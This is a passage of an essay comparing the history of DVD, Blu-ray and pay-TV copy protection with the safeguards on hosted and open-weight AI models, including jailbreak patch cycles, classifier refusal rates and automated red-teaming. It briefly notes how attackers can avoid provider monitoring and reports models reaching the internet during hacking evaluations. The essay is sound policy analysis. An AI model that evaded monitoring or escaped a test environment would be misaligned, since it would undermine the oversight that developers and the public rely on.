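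Each player had its own unlocking key, and each disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of the key to its film. According to Schneier, anyone who extracted one player's key could therefore unlock every disc. In 1999 programmers found such a key in a poorly protected software player. That October Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a program that let people without technical skill decrypt DVDs. Industry lawyers obtained injunctions against websites that carried it, and protesters responded by printing the code on T-shirts and setting it to music. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003.

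The designers of CSS had planned for a stolen key. Studios were supposed to be able to make new discs that a compromised manufacturer's players could not open, but the weak cryptography let attackers get around this. Kocher and colleagues think the plan would have failed anyway, because the public would not have accepted new films that refused to play on a major brand. Repairing CSS would have made every existing player obsolete, since DVD players had no equivalent of the card that Sky could replace by post.

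The industry did better with AACS, the system for Blu-ray and its rival HD-DVD. It used a standard 128-bit cipher and had a workable way to exclude compromised players. IEEE Spectrum's *Loser DVD Copy Protection Take 2* explains that an excluded player could still open old discs but not new releases. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, predicted a "gradual meltdown" because the industry was too slow to exclude players whose keys had leaked.

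CITP's *AACS* (2007) treats this as a race. The value of protecting a disc falls with the number of days since its release, t, in proportion to

exp(−t/L)

Here L is the number of days in which the disc earns about 63% of that value. Attackers compromise a new player every C days on average, and are equally likely to do so on any day. Suppose they immediately use it to unlock every disc on sale, and the industry immediately excludes that player from later discs. It follows that the protection preserves, on average, this share of a disc's value:

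C / (C + L)

If L is 60 days, the studio keeps a third of the value when attackers compromise a player every 30 days, and 80% when they need 240 days. Any delay in excluding a compromised player reduces the studio's share, because attackers can also unlock discs released in the meantime.

Kocher and colleagues proposed putting a small security program on each disc, so that a studio could change its defences with every release. Their company had patents on the idea and stood to profit from it. TV Technology's *Content security delaying death of traditional set-top box* reports that Kocher later led the team that developed BD+, a security system for Blu-ray discs. Even this approach could protect only new discs, because nobody could change those already sold.

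### Software that stays on the server

Early personal computer programs had the same weakness as DVDs, because the customer had the whole product. Companies made their programs check for a plug-in device or a mark on the disk, and hobbyists removed the check and put the program online. Anderson concludes that hobbyists will eventually break any such scheme unless some essential part of the program runs where customers can't copy it.

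In 2008 he suggested that selling software as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection. The industry has since moved to that model, and he now writes that the issue of copy protection "goes away". Customers pay a subscription to use a program on the company's servers, so they have no complete copy to pass on.

A hosted AI model is also an online service. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends this arrangement because people can use the model as a tool without getting the information needed to rebuild or alter it. The provider can limit how many requests each person makes, set different rules for different customers and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

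However, online software companies solved an easier problem. Their servers need to check only whether a customer has paid, which they can do exactly. The program also runs without leaving the server, whereas a film has to reach the viewer, which is why streaming services such as Netflix still use copy protection.

A hosted model's weights stay on the server, but its answers go to the user, who can keep and share them. Hosting stops people from altering the model, as long as nobody steals the weights, but the provider can't take back a dangerous answer. Shevlane also notes that people could train a new model on the answers, which a provider can make harder by limiting requests.

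An open-weight model is much more like a DVD. The developer can protect the next release better, but can't repair the copies people already have. Unlike a film studio, which has to put the film on the disc, the developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Experiments with small models suggest that this can work for some subjects.

Holding back a minor component achieves much less. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because its replies were often offensive, but users could find substitute code online. Shevlane argues that partial disclosure rarely works for a technology with both good and bad uses, because people know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

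Some models fall between these two kinds. A company can put an encrypted model on a customer's device and store the key in a protected chip, for example in a self-driving car that can't rely on an internet connection. Like a pay-TV smartcard, the chip puts the secret in the customer's hands. The record of those cards suggests such protection could last years with a good chip or fail within months with a poor one. Shevlane calls controlling software on a user's own machine "an uphill struggle".

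### A key is exact, but harm is not

A control word is either right or wrong, so pay-TV designers could use a longer key without inconveniencing subscribers, provided the equipment supported it. AI safeguards have no equally exact test for whether a request is harmful, so a stricter classifier will usually refuse more honest people as well.

Small error rates matter because dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic's final 2026 design refused 0.05% of real traffic. Suppose a service received 100 million requests a day, of which 100 were dangerous. At that rate it would refuse 50,000 requests a day, and even if those included all 100 dangerous ones, 499 of every 500 refused requests would be harmless. The developer would hear many more complaints about refusals than reports of attacks, and would be under constant pressure to relax the rules.

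Developers are unlikely to find an equivalent of DES, a component so sound that attackers give up on it and attack other parts of the system. Cryptographers have proved that a filter much weaker than the model it protects can have gaps that it cannot detect. Safeguards will probably be strictest on a few narrow subjects, such as biological weapons, where a developer can describe the danger fairly well and few customers have a legitimate reason to ask. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, protection was already much stronger against biological misuse than against other harmful content.

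### What the operator can see and change

Satellite broadcasters received no data back from their viewers, so DirecTV had to look for pirates in equipment sellers' customer lists. More generally, according to TV Technology, a two-way connection gives a company more control over how each customer uses its service.

A pay-TV pirate could experiment on a card at home, unobserved, until something worked. A hosted AI model's provider receives every request, so the slow trial and error that defeated many research prototypes leaves a record. An attacker can still reduce the risk of detection by using many accounts or by practising on an open-weight model first.

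Pay-TV operators had one advantage over AI providers, because pirates had to advertise their cards and operators could buy them. A person who wants an AI's help with a weapon has nothing to sell and strong reasons to keep quiet. The AI provider may have the dangerous conversation in its records without recognising it.

Once a provider knows about a break, it can act much faster than an operator that has to replace cards. Fable 5 took 19 days to return, but this was not purely an engineering delay. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department first reviewed the national security concerns.

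The developer of a hosted model can also change every part of the system, whereas Sky was tied to its old decoders and scrambling method. Kuhn records that Sky did not end its VideoCrypt broadcasts until 1 October 2001, about six years after he had unscrambled them without a card, using a supercomputer to keep up with the signal. A known jailbreak of a hosted model should last only days or weeks if the developer is willing to fix it, though an unreported one could last much longer.

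### Lost revenue and irreversible harm

Pay-TV operators and film studios could still make money after their protection was broken. Kocher and colleagues argue that film companies can tolerate much more piracy than banks can tolerate fraud, because a pirated film is a missed sale, not money taken from an account. DVD encryption failed completely in 1999, yet by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. Some copying even helped software companies because, as Anderson notes, people who liked a pirated program often bought it later or persuaded their employer to.

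Pirates also needed continuous service, since they could watch a channel only while their cards worked. A countermeasure made the cards worthless until somebody fixed them. But if a model gives someone instructions for a weapon, the instructions still work after the developer blocks the jailbreak.

The Blu-ray formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose attackers find a serious jailbreak once a year, and each one releases all the model's information on a subject. The value of keeping something secret declines as before.

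| What the safeguard protects | L, the time over which secrecy loses most of its value | Share of the value preserved |
|---|---|---|
| A newly released film | 60 days | 86% |
| A software flaw that programmers will soon fix | 90 days | 80% |
| Instructions for a weapon | 20 years | 5% |

The time scales are illustrative, and the calculation exaggerates the danger because a jailbreak releases only what somebody asks for, and that person may not share it. The last row still shows why quick recovery, which kept pay-TV companies in business, helps much less when a secret stays dangerous for decades. A developer protecting such a secret has to make the first serious break rare. For help with hacking, a cycle of bypass and patch may be tolerable because programmers can fix the software flaws, although an attacker could still do great damage first.

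Dangerous projects that need a model's help over several months are more like pay-TV, because the developer can interrupt them. This protection will weaken if models become able to provide more of that help in a single session.

### Automated attack and defence

Pay-TV pirates needed scarce specialists and laboratory equipment. AI models can now do much of the search for weaknesses in other AI models, as Google DeepMind's team of 16 agents did.

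Capable models can also cause trouble during tests. OpenAI reported incidents in 2026 in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking ability. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the cybersecurity classifiers. These incidents are evidence of the models' abilities, not evidence that anyone defeated the safeguards on OpenAI's products.

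Williams-King and colleagues warn that defenders can't stay ahead if a new attack costs far less than a new defence. Sky was in that position, largely because it had to replace millions of cards. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can automate much of the work of retraining a classifier, and a single installation then protects every user.

The developer of a hosted model can also run the automated search before outsiders do. Its own testers can read the model's private reasoning and make unlimited attempts, while an outsider has to avoid being banned. An outsider who uses another company's hosted model to plan the attack may also run into that company's safeguards. Automation could therefore help defenders of hosted models more than attackers, if the developer spends enough on testing and acts on the results.

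That advantage may not last long for any particular set of safeguards. Open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by roughly six to eight months. If the gap stays the same, outsiders will be able to run an attacker as strong as the developer's own within a year, on their own machines and without supervision. The developer would have to test and renew its safeguards at about that pace.

For open-weight models, automation mainly helps the attacker. A program can search a downloaded copy for weaknesses without an account, a limit on attempts or anyone watching.
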